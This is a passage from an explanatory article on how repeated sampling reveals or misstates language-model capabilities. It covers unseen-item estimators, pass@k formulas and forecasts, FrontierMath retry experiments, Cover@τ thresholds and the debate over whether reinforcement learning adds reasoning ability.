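The estimates are also far noisier at t = 100. For most models, the estimator counts the theorems seen once, twice, and so on up to eight times, and multiplies each count by a fixed weight. At t = 100 the weights are roughly 7.7, −26, 52, −65, 52, −26, 7 and −1. If a theorem seen three times had come up once more, its weight would have changed from 52 to −65, lowering the estimated total by about 117. At t = 3 the same change lowers the estimate by only 18.

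The estimated totals for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 differ by 125. If two of the theorems that GPT-4o named three times in its 30,000 lists had each appeared once more, GPT-3.5 would again have the higher total. The standard error is also likely to be larger than the difference. Under Efron and Thisted's variance formula, it would be about 330 for a model that had named just ten theorems at each frequency from one to eight. The reversal therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o knows more theorems than GPT-3.5.

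Some of the estimates are impossible if read literally. Every item in a strict count is also in the looser one, so the looser count must have at least as many unseen items. The estimated totals for DeepSeek are 241 theorems but only 203 mathematical results of all kinds, including theorems. For Mistral, they are 1,723 diseases of particular body parts but only 1,276 diseases altogether. For Qwen, the method predicts 95 unseen diseases of particular body parts but no unseen diseases overall. Such contradictions occur in four of the eighteen comparisons, including one for Gemini's theorems.

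The twenty names in one answer are also not independent draws. The Pythagorean theorem, for example, appears almost exactly once in each of GPT-4o's lists. This has little effect on the estimate, which uses only theorems seen a handful of times. Clusters of rare theorems from an obscure field matter more, because one list may then add several singletons at once. The counts would then vary more from sample to sample than the usual error formulas assume.

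If each list counts as a single draw, as Eriksson proposes, the sample has 30,000 draws instead of 600,000, which makes t = 100 even harder to justify. The test on hidden data probably includes the effect of dependence between items in the same list, since it shuffled responses, but it only goes up to t = 3.

A different estimator might also give different totals. Ma and Yang (2025), in *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms*, fit a whole distribution of item frequencies to the counts and use it to predict how many new items will appear. They tested this on Shakespeare's sonnets, using 60 of the 154 to predict the number of new words in a sample from the rest. Their method followed the true number more closely than the smoothed Good–Toulmin estimator did, especially at t of 1 or more, but it was helped by an earlier estimate of Shakespeare's total vocabulary that they supplied.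 They did not apply the method to the theorem lists.

### Ratios that come from the formula

Li and colleagues summarize the seen knowledge ratio as 20–50%, but only 14 of the 36 ratios for theorems and diseases fall in that range. Under the strict count, only one of the nine theorem ratios does. GPT-3.5, for example, has ratios of 82% for theorems and 96% for diseases of particular body parts. The ratios for other tasks are much more uniform, but much of that uniformity comes from the estimator.

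Two of these tasks use 340 biomedical questions from the BioASQ test set. Each question comes with relevant papers, which experts have labeled with subject keywords. In the retrieval task, the model writes a search query for PubMed, a database of medical papers, and is credited with the keywords of every relevant paper the search finds. DeepSeek-V3 found the most keywords, 2,260, but its estimated total of 7,750 is lower than GPT-3.5's 10,367.

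In the question-answering task, every model receives the same excerpts from the relevant papers. A model that answers correctly gets credit for all the keywords attached to those papers, even if the question only required a yes or no. Gemini answered none of the questions that required a specific fact correctly, but still got credit for 2,222 keywords.

In both tasks, the models gave one answer per question, and the estimate predicts what they would get on 34,000 further questions. The unseen items in the estimate are therefore mostly keywords from questions the models were not asked, so they do not show that a model would do better if asked the same questions again.

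The seen knowledge ratios for question answering lie between 10% and 15%, and they can be predicted almost exactly without knowing how often each keyword appeared. If every keyword appeared once, the estimator would multiply the number seen by a constant that depends only on t and on k, the number of counts it uses. At t = 100, this constant is 6.8 for k = 6, 8.7 for k = 8 and 10.5 for k = 10.

| Model | k | Keywords seen | Reported total | Total if every keyword appeared once |
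|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 2,351 | 19,965 | 20,340 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8 | 1,850 | 15,733 | 16,006 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8 | 1,928 | 14,270 | 16,680 |
| Llama 3 3B | 8 | 1,653 | 14,199 | 14,301 |
| Mistral 7B | 10 | 630 | 6,596 | 6,597 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6 | 1,585 | 10,710 | 10,771 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | 2,023 | 17,230 | 17,502 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | 2,290 | 19,744 | 19,812 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6 | 2,222 | 14,898 | 15,099 |

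Eight of the nine reported totals are within 2% of the figure in the last column. The ratios therefore differ between models mostly because the analysis used different values of k. Gemini has nearly as many keywords as DeepSeek, but its total is almost 5,000 lower because k was 6 for Gemini and 8 for DeepSeek. With k = 8, Gemini's total would be about 19,000.

Li and colleagues also measured diversity with two open-ended prompts. They asked each model 1,000 times for a possible use of language models and 1,000 times for a job that a language model might dream of having. They then converted the answers into vectors that represent their meaning and grouped answers whose vectors were close together. For seven of the nine models, the seen knowledge ratio was between 21% and 24% on both prompts.

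The ratios suggest that models all tend to show only a modest part of what they could generate. But this analysis used k = 6 for every model, so any models whose counts have a similar shape would get similar ratios. For example, suppose 70% of the groups contain one answer and the rest follow the power law described earlier. The ratio would be about 24% with k = 6 and 20% with k = 8, even if the model could produce new ideas without limit. Li and colleagues found much the same ratio when they changed the threshold for grouping answers, but they used the same estimator in that test.

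### Stored knowledge or varied answers?

Even a perfect estimate would describe only the answers to one prompt at one set of sampling settings. In tests by Li and colleagues, a shorter theorem prompt that didn't ask for variety or rare theorems lowered both the number of theorems seen and the estimated total. Asking for 10 names instead of 20 also lowered both. They also compared temperatures of 0.7 and 1, with and without nucleus sampling at 0.9, and got the highest counts and estimated totals at temperature 1 without nucleus sampling. The model's stored knowledge was the same in all these tests, so a measure of it should not have changed.

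The comparison between models raises the same doubt. If the estimates measured knowledge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would know 201 theorems and a 3-billion-parameter Llama would know 1,331. More likely, Claude gives nearly the same list every time, while Llama varies its answers more. In the BioASQ retrieval task, where a model has to write a useful search for each question, the small Llama scored only 79 keywords and GPT-4o scored 2,015. That task measures search skill as well as knowledge, but it shows that a long list of theorems is weak evidence of general ability.

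Models differ in how varied their answers are to the diversity prompts, which don't test knowledge. DeepSeek described only 7 different dream jobs in 1,000 answers, and its estimated total is 10, but it could probably describe an eleventh. Which model gives more varied answers also depends on the prompt. GPT-3.5 gave about twice as many different uses of language models as GPT-4o, but GPT-4o gave three times as many different dream jobs.

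Training may explain some of these differences. In an August 2025 talk, Li noted that post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, changes how a model expresses its knowledge. If post-training makes a model repeat one good list, the model could name fewer different theorems without having lost any knowledge. Direct questions can also fail to reveal what a model knows. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao et al., 2026) finds that models hold significantly more facts than their question-answering accuracy shows.

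KnowSum is still useful for a narrower purpose. Apart from mistakes in checking, the number of items seen is a lower bound on what a model can name. The estimator can also predict how many new items a moderately larger sample would add. With 7,500 lists, for example, a tester can forecast fairly well how many new items the next 22,500 will add. Such a forecast can show that a short sample is incomplete and help the tester decide whether to pay for more queries.

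Naming a theorem is also a very limited form of knowledge. A model could list the Hahn–Banach theorem in every answer without being able to state it, prove it or recognise when to use it. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and would like to count proof techniques too, but a program cannot easily identify which techniques a proof uses or detect when two proofs use the same one.

### Lists with a known answer

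Omissions from a list are easier to measure when the complete answer is known. Chen and Fleming (2026), in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, built such a test from 100 patents. They gave Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5, GPT-4o and Qwen-VL the description of a technical system and asked for a complete list of its components of a given kind, such as sensors.

The model had just received a document containing all the components, but its answer to a single request listed an average of 65.6% of them. Combining its answers to four differently worded requests raised this to 92.1%.

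If every component had the same 65.6% chance of appearing in each answer, and the answers were independent, four requests would have found 98.6% of them. The actual figure was lower, which suggests that some components are consistently harder to find, as rare theorems are. The requests were worded differently, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of new wording from the effect of asking again. It also tests reading, so it cannot show how much of a model's stored knowledge a list would miss.

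### Estimating the number of distinct meanings

Another line of research applies the same statistics to much smaller samples, often only ten answers to one question, to detect when a model is unsure. If a question has one correct answer and the model gives five incompatible ones, at least four are wrong. A larger number of different answers is therefore a sign of uncertainty here, while KnowSum counts it as more knowledge.

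In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) estimate how many distinct meanings a model's answers to a question could have. They first group the sampled answers, using a second model to judge whether two answers imply each other. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" would normally go in the same group. They then estimate how many groups are missing from the sample.

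One of their estimates of the total number of meanings uses the Good–Turing formula. Suppose ten answers contain four meanings, which appear five times, three times, once and once. Two of the ten answers have meanings that appear only once, which suggests that the four meanings cover 80% of the probability. If they also make up 80% of all the meanings, there are 4/0.8 = 5 in total. In general, if n answers contain S meanings, f₁ of which appear only once, the estimate is Sn/(n − f₁). The estimate tends to be too low when the unseen meanings are rarer than the seen ones.

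The formula divides by zero when all ten answers differ in meaning. McCabe and colleagues combine it with a method that treats the answers as points in a network. The link between two answers is stronger when the second model assigns a higher probability to each implying the other. The method then estimates the number of clusters from the network, and this estimate need not be a whole number. The combined method uses the larger of the two estimates, or the network estimate alone if every answer has a different meaning.

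This solves the division problem but can give strange results. If ten answers contain nine meanings, one of them twice, the Good–Turing formula gives 9 × 10/2 = 45. If all ten answers have different meanings, the network method can give at most 10. The estimate can therefore drop from 45 to 10 or less when no meaning repeats, although that is the strongest sign that many meanings are missing from the sample.

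McCabe and colleagues could not check their estimate of the number of meanings directly, because nobody knows the true number. Instead, they tested its effect on semantic entropy, which measures how evenly a model's answers are spread over different meanings. Entropy is zero if every answer means the same thing. A calculation that ignores unseen meanings usually underestimates entropy, so they used their estimate to correct it.

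The test compared results from ten answers with a reference value from a hundred, using five models with up to 12 billion parameters and four sets of questions. The correction gave a smaller average squared error than the uncorrected calculation in all twenty combinations of model and question set. For Gemma 3 12B on biomedical questions, the error fell from 1.79 to 0.69. But a hundred answers is also a limited sample, so the test can't show whether the method accounts for meanings that would take thousands of answers to appear.

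The correction can also make the entropy estimate too high. On three questions, a hundred answers from Gemma contained only two meanings, and both happened to appear in the first ten. One of them was very rare, but because it appeared early, the method adjusted for other, unseen meanings, and the corrected entropy was about ten times too high.

McCabe and colleagues also asked GPT-4o-mini 131 questions with several correct answers, such as naming a piece by Beethoven, and collected a hundred responses to each. A human grouped the responses by meaning. The number of different meanings correlated only weakly with the number of correct answers that exist. This is further evidence that the variety of a model's answers to one prompt is a poor guide to how many answers it could give, although the experiment did not test which correct answers GPT-4o-mini knew.

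McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, try to estimate the missing mass more accurately from very small samples. If the missing mass is m, the seen meanings share the remaining 1 − m, and the unseen ones share m equally. These probabilities determine how much mass a sample of that size should miss on average, and they choose the m that equals this average. In the example with four meanings in ten answers, assuming one unseen meaning gives an estimate of about 12%, while Good–Turing gives 20%.

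In simulations with ten draws, entropy estimates based on this method had the lowest average error of the eight methods tested whenever there were more categories than draws. The method requires an estimate of the number of categories, and McCabe and Huang note that estimating that number reliably takes at least about K/log K draws when there are K categories. Ten draws are too few once there are more than 35 categories. The corrected entropy from the earlier paper still scored higher than the new method at flagging wrong answers from language models.

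## Experiments that give a model many attempts at the same problem

Lists are hard to score because the tester rarely knows what a complete list would contain. Programming tasks and maths problems with a single answer are easier to score because a program can check every attempt. The usual measure is pass@k, the expected share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. For a single problem it is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the probability that one attempt succeeds, and for a benchmark it is the average of these values.

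### Estimating pass@k

A tester can estimate pass@10 more reliably by making more than ten attempts at each problem and applying a formula from Chen and colleagues' *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Making only ten attempts and recording whether any succeeded gives a noisy, all-or-nothing result for each problem.

Suppose a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them succeed. Pick any k of the n attempts. They are independent, so the chance that all k fail is (1 − p)^k, which is what the tester wants to know. This is true of every possible choice of k attempts, so the share of choices that contain only failures has an expected value of exactly (1 − p)^k. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n − c, k) ways to choose them from the failures alone. The estimate is therefore

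pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

With 2 successes in 20 attempts, pass@1 is 10%. There are 15,504 ways to choose five of the 20 attempts, and 8,568 of them contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 8,568/15,504, or 45%. The estimate of pass@10 is 76%, and pass@19 is 100% because any 19 of the attempts include at least one success.

Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k underestimates pass@k on average. With the observed rate of 10%, this shortcut gives 41% for pass@5 and 65% for pass@10. For example, a tester might use two attempts to estimate pass@2 on a problem with a true success rate of 50%, where the correct pass@2 is 75%. A quarter of the time both attempts fail and the shortcut gives 0. Half the time one succeeds and it gives 75%, and a quarter of the time both succeed and it gives 100%. The average is 62.5%. The formula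 with combinations gives 0, 100% and 100% in the same three cases, which averages to the correct 75%.

The formula works only for k up to n. It also returns zero for any problem the model never solved, although 20 failures in a row are consistent with a success rate as high as 14%.

### Large Language Monkeys

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of how much extra attempts can reveal. They gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem in sets of maths and programming problems. They stopped at 250 attempts per problem on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, because each attempt takes many steps. The model has to edit the code until the project's own tests pass.

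| Model | Task | Attempts per problem | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 250 | 15.9% | 56% |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests (competitive programming) | 10,000 | 0.02% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-160M | MATH (competition maths) | 10,000 | 0.27% | 57% |
| Eight Pythia models | CodeContests | 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

The best single-attempt score on SWE-bench Lite at the time was 43%, from a system that combined two stronger models. A tester who gave DeepSeek's model one attempt per bug would have ranked it far below that system and not known that it could fix more than half of the bugs.

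The Pythia results on maths need more caution than results on code. The grader checks only the final answer, so some of a tiny model's successes over 10,000 attempts may be lucky guesses. A program that passes a set of tests is harder to produce by luck.

The last row shows that repeated attempts don't always uncover a capability. The Pythia models never solved a CodeContests problem, and by the rule of three, 10,000 failures put the success rate on each problem below 0.03%. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code.

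A high pass@k is also less useful when there is no way to check the answers. With 10,000 attempts per problem, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer for 98.4% of the MATH problems. But when Brown and colleagues picked one final answer per problem, by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, their best method got about 41% of the problems right.

### Why coverage rises smoothly

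After 250 attempts at each bug in SWE-bench Lite, 44% of the bugs remained unfixed. If every bug had had the same 15.9% chance of being fixed on each attempt, 25 attempts would have been enough to fix nearly 99% of them. A bug with a 1% success rate has only an 8% chance of remaining unfixed after 250 attempts, so the success rate on most of the remaining bugs must have been below 1%.

Schaeffer and co-authors show in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) that differences in success rates between problems explain the shape of the curves. On a single problem, the chance of failing every attempt shrinks by the same factor with each attempt, so it falls exponentially. They confirmed this for Pythia models on 128 MATH problems and for jailbreaking prompts, which try to make a model break its safety rules. The average failure rate over many problems falls much more slowly,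 roughly as a power of the number of attempts, k.

After k attempts, a model has probably solved most problems with success rates well above 1/k and few with rates well below it. Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 therefore mainly adds problems with success rates between about 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. If each further tenfold range of success rates contains some problems, coverage keeps rising as attempts increase.

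If the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of k straight failures is 1/(k + 1), or 9% after 10 attempts, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000. More generally, if the share of problems with a success rate below x is proportional to x^α for small x, the unsolved share falls like k^(−α). Halving the unsolved share takes twice as many attempts when α = 1, but about ten times as many when α = 0.3, because there are many more very hard problems.

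The number of attempts can also affect forecasts about larger models. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters on 128 grade-school maths problems and fitted a curve relating pass@k to the computation used in training. With one attempt per problem, the fitted pass rate levelled off at roughly 14%. With a hundred or more attempts, that ceiling disappeared. Other model families have scored far above 14% in a single attempt, so the ceiling was not a limit on language models in general.

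### Choosing which prompts to sample more

The same arithmetic applies to unsafe answers. In the AIRBench test by Broadwater and Broadwater, Qwen gave at least one unsafe answer to 771 prompts when it answered each prompt 5 times, and to 1,554 when it answered each 150 times. If every prompt had had the average unsafe rate of 7.5%, Qwen would have given an unsafe answer to about 1,840 prompts in the first run and to practically all 5,694 in the second. The risk was concentrated in a minority of prompts, many of which led to unsafe answers only rarely.

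Drawing 150 answers for every prompt requires more than 850,000 answers, so Broadwater and Broadwater tried to predict which prompts were worth sampling further. In the first run, 4,923 prompts produced five safe answers out of five. The researchers trained a classifier using only the results of that run. It predicted unsafe answers from features of each prompt's wording and from an embedding, a vector that represents the prompt's meaning.

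They divided the prompts into five groups and scored each group with a classifier trained on the other four. Prompts with the same intent always went into the same group, so the classifier could not do well just by recognising reworded versions of its training prompts.

Of the 4,923 prompts, 790 (16%) produced an unsafe answer in the second run. Among the tenth that the classifier ranked as riskiest, 41% did. A tester who examined only that tenth would find about a quarter of the hidden failures, two and a half times as many as in a random tenth. The gain was smaller for Gemma, 7.1% against 3.8%.

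Much simpler methods worked nearly as well for Qwen. Ranking prompts by their similarity to the five closest prompts that had already failed gave 2.4 times the random rate, compared with 2.54 times for the classifier. Most of the benefit seems to come from choosing prompts similar to known failures. Part of it may also come from predictable grading mistakes, because the same automated grader labelled both runs. If the grader tends to misjudge a certain kind of prompt, the classifier can learn that pattern as well.

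In a capability test, the equivalent strategy would be to make extra attempts at unsolved problems that resemble solved ones. Broadwater and Broadwater did not try this, and it would help less in finding a skill unlike any the model had already shown.

### Forecasting from a few attempts

A tester who can't run more attempts can try to forecast the results from fewer. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, predicted pass@k for k between 10 and 1,000 from an average of 1 to 100 attempts per problem.

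Researchers at the time most often plotted measured pass@k values on logarithmic axes, fitted a straight line and extended it. Kazdan and colleagues object that all the points come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and that an ordinary fit ignores how much noisier some points are than others. A more serious problem is that the early part of the curve depends mostly on fairly easy problems. If a few very hard problems determine the curve's shape after a thousand attempts, a line fitted to the first ten can be badly wrong there.

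They model the success rates directly instead. They assume that the rates follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Depending on the parameters, it can pile up near 0, near 1, at both ends or in the middle. They choose the values that make the observed numbers of successes most likely. The forecast chance of k straight failures is then a product of k factors,

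β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1).

With α = β = 1, the success rates are spread evenly and the product is 1/(k + 1), as before. The method sensibly treats zero successes in ten attempts as evidence of a low success rate rather than setting the rate to zero.

Kazdan and colleagues also give each new attempt to the problem that looks hardest so far. When k is large, easy problems add almost nothing to the uncertainty in the pass@k estimate. According to their variance formula, to estimate pass@100, a tester should concentrate attempts on problems with success rates around 0.5% and make very few on those at 10%.

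They compared the forecasts with results from 10,000 real attempts per problem. Their method matched or beat the earlier methods for every model and budget they tested. The choice of problems helped a lot in simulations with a few very hard problems among many easy ones, but they could not isolate how much it contributed on the real data.

### What n attempts cannot determine

These forecasts depend on the assumption that the beta distribution has the right shape. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, proved that estimating pass@k from n attempts per problem requires some such assumption when k is larger than n.

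Suppose a model gets one attempt at each problem and solves half of them. It might have a 50% chance on every problem, in which case pass@2, the share of problems solved at least once in two attempts, is 75%. Or it might always solve half of the problems and never solve the others, in which case pass@2 is 50%. Adding more problems to the benchmark doesn't distinguish these cases, because the model would still solve half of them on one attempt in either case.

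More attempts per problem narrow down how a model's success rates could be distributed across problems, but different distributions can still produce the same results. Suppose one model's success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while another model has a rate of 21.1% on half of the problems and 78.9% on the rest. With three attempts per problem, both will on average solve a quarter of the problems zero times, a quarter once, a quarter twice and a quarter three times. After 100 attempts per problem, however, the first model will on average still have about 1% of problems unsolved, while the second will have practically none.

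The proof uses moments, the averages of p, p², p³ and so on over all problems. The chance of getting exactly c successes in n attempts is a polynomial in p of degree n, so the observed counts depend only on the first n moments. The chance of k straight failures, (1 − p)^k, also involves higher powers of p when k exceeds n. Two sets of success rates can agree on the first n moments and differ on the next. Singh and Singh note a few exceptions, where only one distribution fits the first n moments. The result applies when the tester treats problems as random draws from a larger population and uses only the overall counts.

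They used the data that Brown and colleagues had released to calculate how precisely 16 attempts per problem could determine the share of problems left unsolved after 1,000 attempts, assuming an unlimited supply of similar problems. In the worst of four cases, Llama-3-70B-Instruct on MATH, the highest possible share was more than 2,600 times the lowest. In the best case, the ratio was 1.5. With 64 attempts per problem, the range for MATH shrank to about 3%. Sixteen attempts can therefore be far too few to say something useful about pass@1,000, but 1,000 are not always necessary. A real benchmark of around a hundred problems would add sampling noise to this uncertainty.

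A forecast can miss a single hard item, as happened with the grade-school maths problems. Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved one problem in only 13 of 10,000 attempts, but solved every other problem in more than a fifth of its attempts. A beta distribution fitted to the overall counts does not capture such an outlier, and Singh and Singh found that its forecast of the unsolved share was at least 85 times too low. The true share was only about 0.2%, so the error would hardly change a benchmark score, but it would matter to a tester who wanted to know about that one problem.

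### A hundred more attempts without a success

Extra attempts sometimes add little, as results on a harder benchmark show. FrontierMath is a set of original problems, written by mathematicians, that typically take an expert hours or days. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the benchmark, describes running OpenAI's GPT-5, at its medium reasoning setting, 32 times on the 290 private problems in the first three difficulty tiers. The answers are mostly large integers or complicated expressions, so guessing is unlikely to help.

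| Attempts per problem | Problems solved at least once | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% |
| 2 | 101 | 35% |
| 4 | 114 | 39% |
| 8 | 123 | 43% |
| 16 | 130 | 45% |
| 32 | 134 | 46% |

The first doubling of the number of attempts added 5.4 percentage points, and the last added only 1.5. Epoch AI extended this trend and estimated that GPT-5 would never get past about 50%, but acknowledged that a very slow rise without any limit would also fit the data.

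The estimate relies on the whole curve, whereas a bound from Singh and Singh uses only q, the share of problems still unsolved after n attempts. The share unsolved after k attempts should lie between q^(k/n), if every problem is equally hard, and q, if all the unsolved problems are impossible. With 54% unsolved after 32 attempts, 64 attempts could solve anywhere from 46% to 71%. The early results rule out 71%, because a model with the same 29% chance on every problem at each attempt would have solved nearly all of them within 32 attempts.

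Epoch AI then tested the estimate directly. It randomly chose ten problems that, according to its records, no model had solved, and ran GPT-5 on each 100 more times. None of the 1,000 new attempts succeeded.

GPT-5 had now failed each of the ten problems 132 times. If its success rate on a problem were 2.2%, it would fail all 132 attempts only 5% of the time, so rates above about 2% are unlikely. That limit is slightly too low, because Epoch AI chose the problems partly on the basis that GPT-5 had failed the first 32 attempts. The 100 new attempts alone give a limit of 3% for each problem, and pooling them across all ten problems gives a limit of 0.3% for the average rate.

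Much lower success rates remain possible. Epoch AI gives the example of a solution that takes ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The model would solve such a problem once in 1,024 attempts on average, and would need 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it at least once. It would fail 132 times in a row with 88% probability, so the experiment would usually miss the capability.

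Ten problems are also a small sample of the 125 that no model had solved. Even if 100 more attempts would solve a quarter of those 125, a random ten would include no solvable problems about 6% of the time. The experiment makes it unlikely that GPT-5 could solve most of the remaining problems in a few percent of attempts, but it is weaker evidence that the total would stay below 50%.

Trying other models and tools revealed more solvable problems than running GPT-5 repeatedly. Together, all the runs Epoch AI had on record, using models from several developers, solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that nothing else had solved. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems in 16 runs, probably because it was the only system that could search the web. Epoch AI guessed that running all these models endlessly would still leave at least 30% of the problems unsolved.

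### Faulty problems and newer models

Some of the unsolved problems may also have had wrong answer keys, in which case a model could give the right answer every time and still score zero. In its 2025 analysis, Epoch AI allowed for errors in 10% of the problems, but a later audit found many more. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 corrected problems and 5 removed ones, out of 300. Not every error would have stopped a correct solution from scoring, but if any of the ten problems had a wrong key, all 132 attempts at it would have failed whatever GPT-5 could do.

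Similar errors have lowered scores in physics. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Sous (2026) had physicists review problems, reference solutions and answers from six benchmarks. Most of the answers they checked that had been marked wrong were marked that way because of faulty questions, reference solutions or grading. After corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score over four attempts rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge. The reviewers repaired some flawed questions and excluded others, so part of the rise comes from the changed set of questions. Sampling more answers would not have exposed these errors unless someone had also read the answers.

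FrontierMath scores have since risen sharply. When Epoch AI added a fourth, harder tier of 50 problems in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, and only three of the problems had been solved in any run by any model. The audit later reduced the tier to 43 problems. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), reports scores of 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 90.2% for Claude Fable 5 and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the last figure to 98%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved the last unsolved problem in the tier.

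These gains came from newer models and corrected answer keys, so they are not evidence that GPT-5 would have solved the same problems with more attempts. In 2025, Epoch AI had proposed checking how much future progress came from problems that some model had already solved once, which would mean better reliability, and how much came from problems that no model had ever solved. When the fourth tier launched, models had solved at most three of the fourth-tier problems they solve now.

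## Whether one success in many attempts shows a capability

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if the model succeeds once, even if every other attempt fails. With enough attempts, this standard becomes too easy to meet. Random guessing on a question with four options has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 tries. Sampling without excluding any tokens can produce any text, so it would eventually produce the answer to any question.

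Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks each token at random from the vocabulary. It could produce any answer a language model has given, but it would have hardly any capabilities.

In practice, luck can produce only some kinds of correct answer. A model that picked tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would write a particular 100-token program about once in 10^470 attempts. One working program in a thousand attempts is therefore good evidence of some skill. One correct multiple-choice answer in sixteen attempts is no evidence, because guessing could easily produce it.

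### Guesses, weak checks and faulty reasoning

If the guessing rate is known, a tester can compare the model's success rate with it. On a four-option question, guessing gives four right answers in 16 attempts on average, and eight or more only 2.7% of the time. A tester might therefore require eight right answers, though a model that only guessed would still pass on about 27 questions out of a thousand.

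The guessing rate is less obvious when the model has to write its own answer. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on probability problems whose answers take only 30 different values. Given 8,192 attempts, it got every problem right at least once. But a program that picked uniformly at random from those 30 values would have a 97% chance of solving any given problem within 100 attempts.

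A weak answer check has a similar effect, because a grader's occasional mistakes add up over many attempts. This may have happened in the AIRBench test. Even programming tests can accept a program with a bug they don't cover.

In mathematics, a model can also reach the right number by bad reasoning. To check for this, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, took grade-school problems that a model had answered correctly in fewer than 5% of its attempts and read the reasoning behind every right answer. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution was sound. On AIME 2024, a much harder competition, the figure was five of six, excluding one unclear case. The model had therefore solved most of these problems by sound reasoning at least once, although the AIME sample is tiny.

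### Two models and a success threshold

Even without lucky answers, the ranking of models by pass@k can depend on k. Suppose model A always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while model B has a 2% chance of solving each task on any attempt. With one attempt per task, A leads by 50% to 2%. B overtakes A at 35 attempts and leads by 99% to 50% at 256.

Dragoi and colleagues propose a measure, Cover@τ, that shows this difference. It is the share of problems that a model solves with a success rate of at least τ. For A, Cover@τ is 50% at every threshold above zero. For B, it is 100% for thresholds up to 2% and zero above that.

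They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds:

pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ, for τ from 0 to 1.

For a single problem with success rate p, Cover@τ is 1 for thresholds up to p and 0 above it. The integral is therefore the total weight from 0 to p, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the problem's pass@k. Averaging over problems gives the formula.

When k is 1, every threshold has the same weight, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. As k grows, the weight shifts to thresholds near zero. At k = 256, 95% of it lies on thresholds below 1.2%, so pass@256 is almost the same whether a model solves a problem 5% of the time or 95%.

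The choice of threshold strongly affected the results. On a harder version of the probability problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was well ahead of its further-trained versions at large k and at thresholds below 1%, but its coverage had dropped sharply by a threshold of 2.5%. Averaged over five kinds of maths problem, it solved 15% of problems at least a fifth of the time, but only 1% at least four-fifths of the time. The best further-trained version solved 34% and 23%, respectively.

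Cover@τ doesn't rule out guessing unless τ is above the guessing rate, which is 3.3% for 30 equally likely answers. Low thresholds also take many attempts to test, because successes at those rates are rare.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning

The same question underlies a long-running argument about how models learn to reason. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Developers have used this method to make models much better at mathematics and programming. Yue and colleagues asked whether it teaches a model to solve new problems or just makes it succeed more often on problems it could already solve.

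In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, models did better on one attempt after this training, but the starting models, called base models, caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts, k, increased. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the base model also solved almost every problem that the trained model solved.

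Yue and colleagues concluded that training sharpens abilities the base model already has and can even narrow the range of problems it solves. They also found that the base model assigns the trained model's solutions probabilities typical of its own likelier outputs. This second finding is thin evidence because it covers only two problems, and a per-token average can't show how many attempts the base model would need to produce a correct solution. In contrast, training a small model on a stronger model's written solutions raised the small model's whole pass@k curve.

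Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reply that many of the correct answers the base model reaches only after many attempts come from wrong reasoning. They count an attempt as a success only if its answer is correct and its reasoning is accurate and complete. By this measure, the trained model beat the base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The difference was much less clear on two easier sets of problems, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

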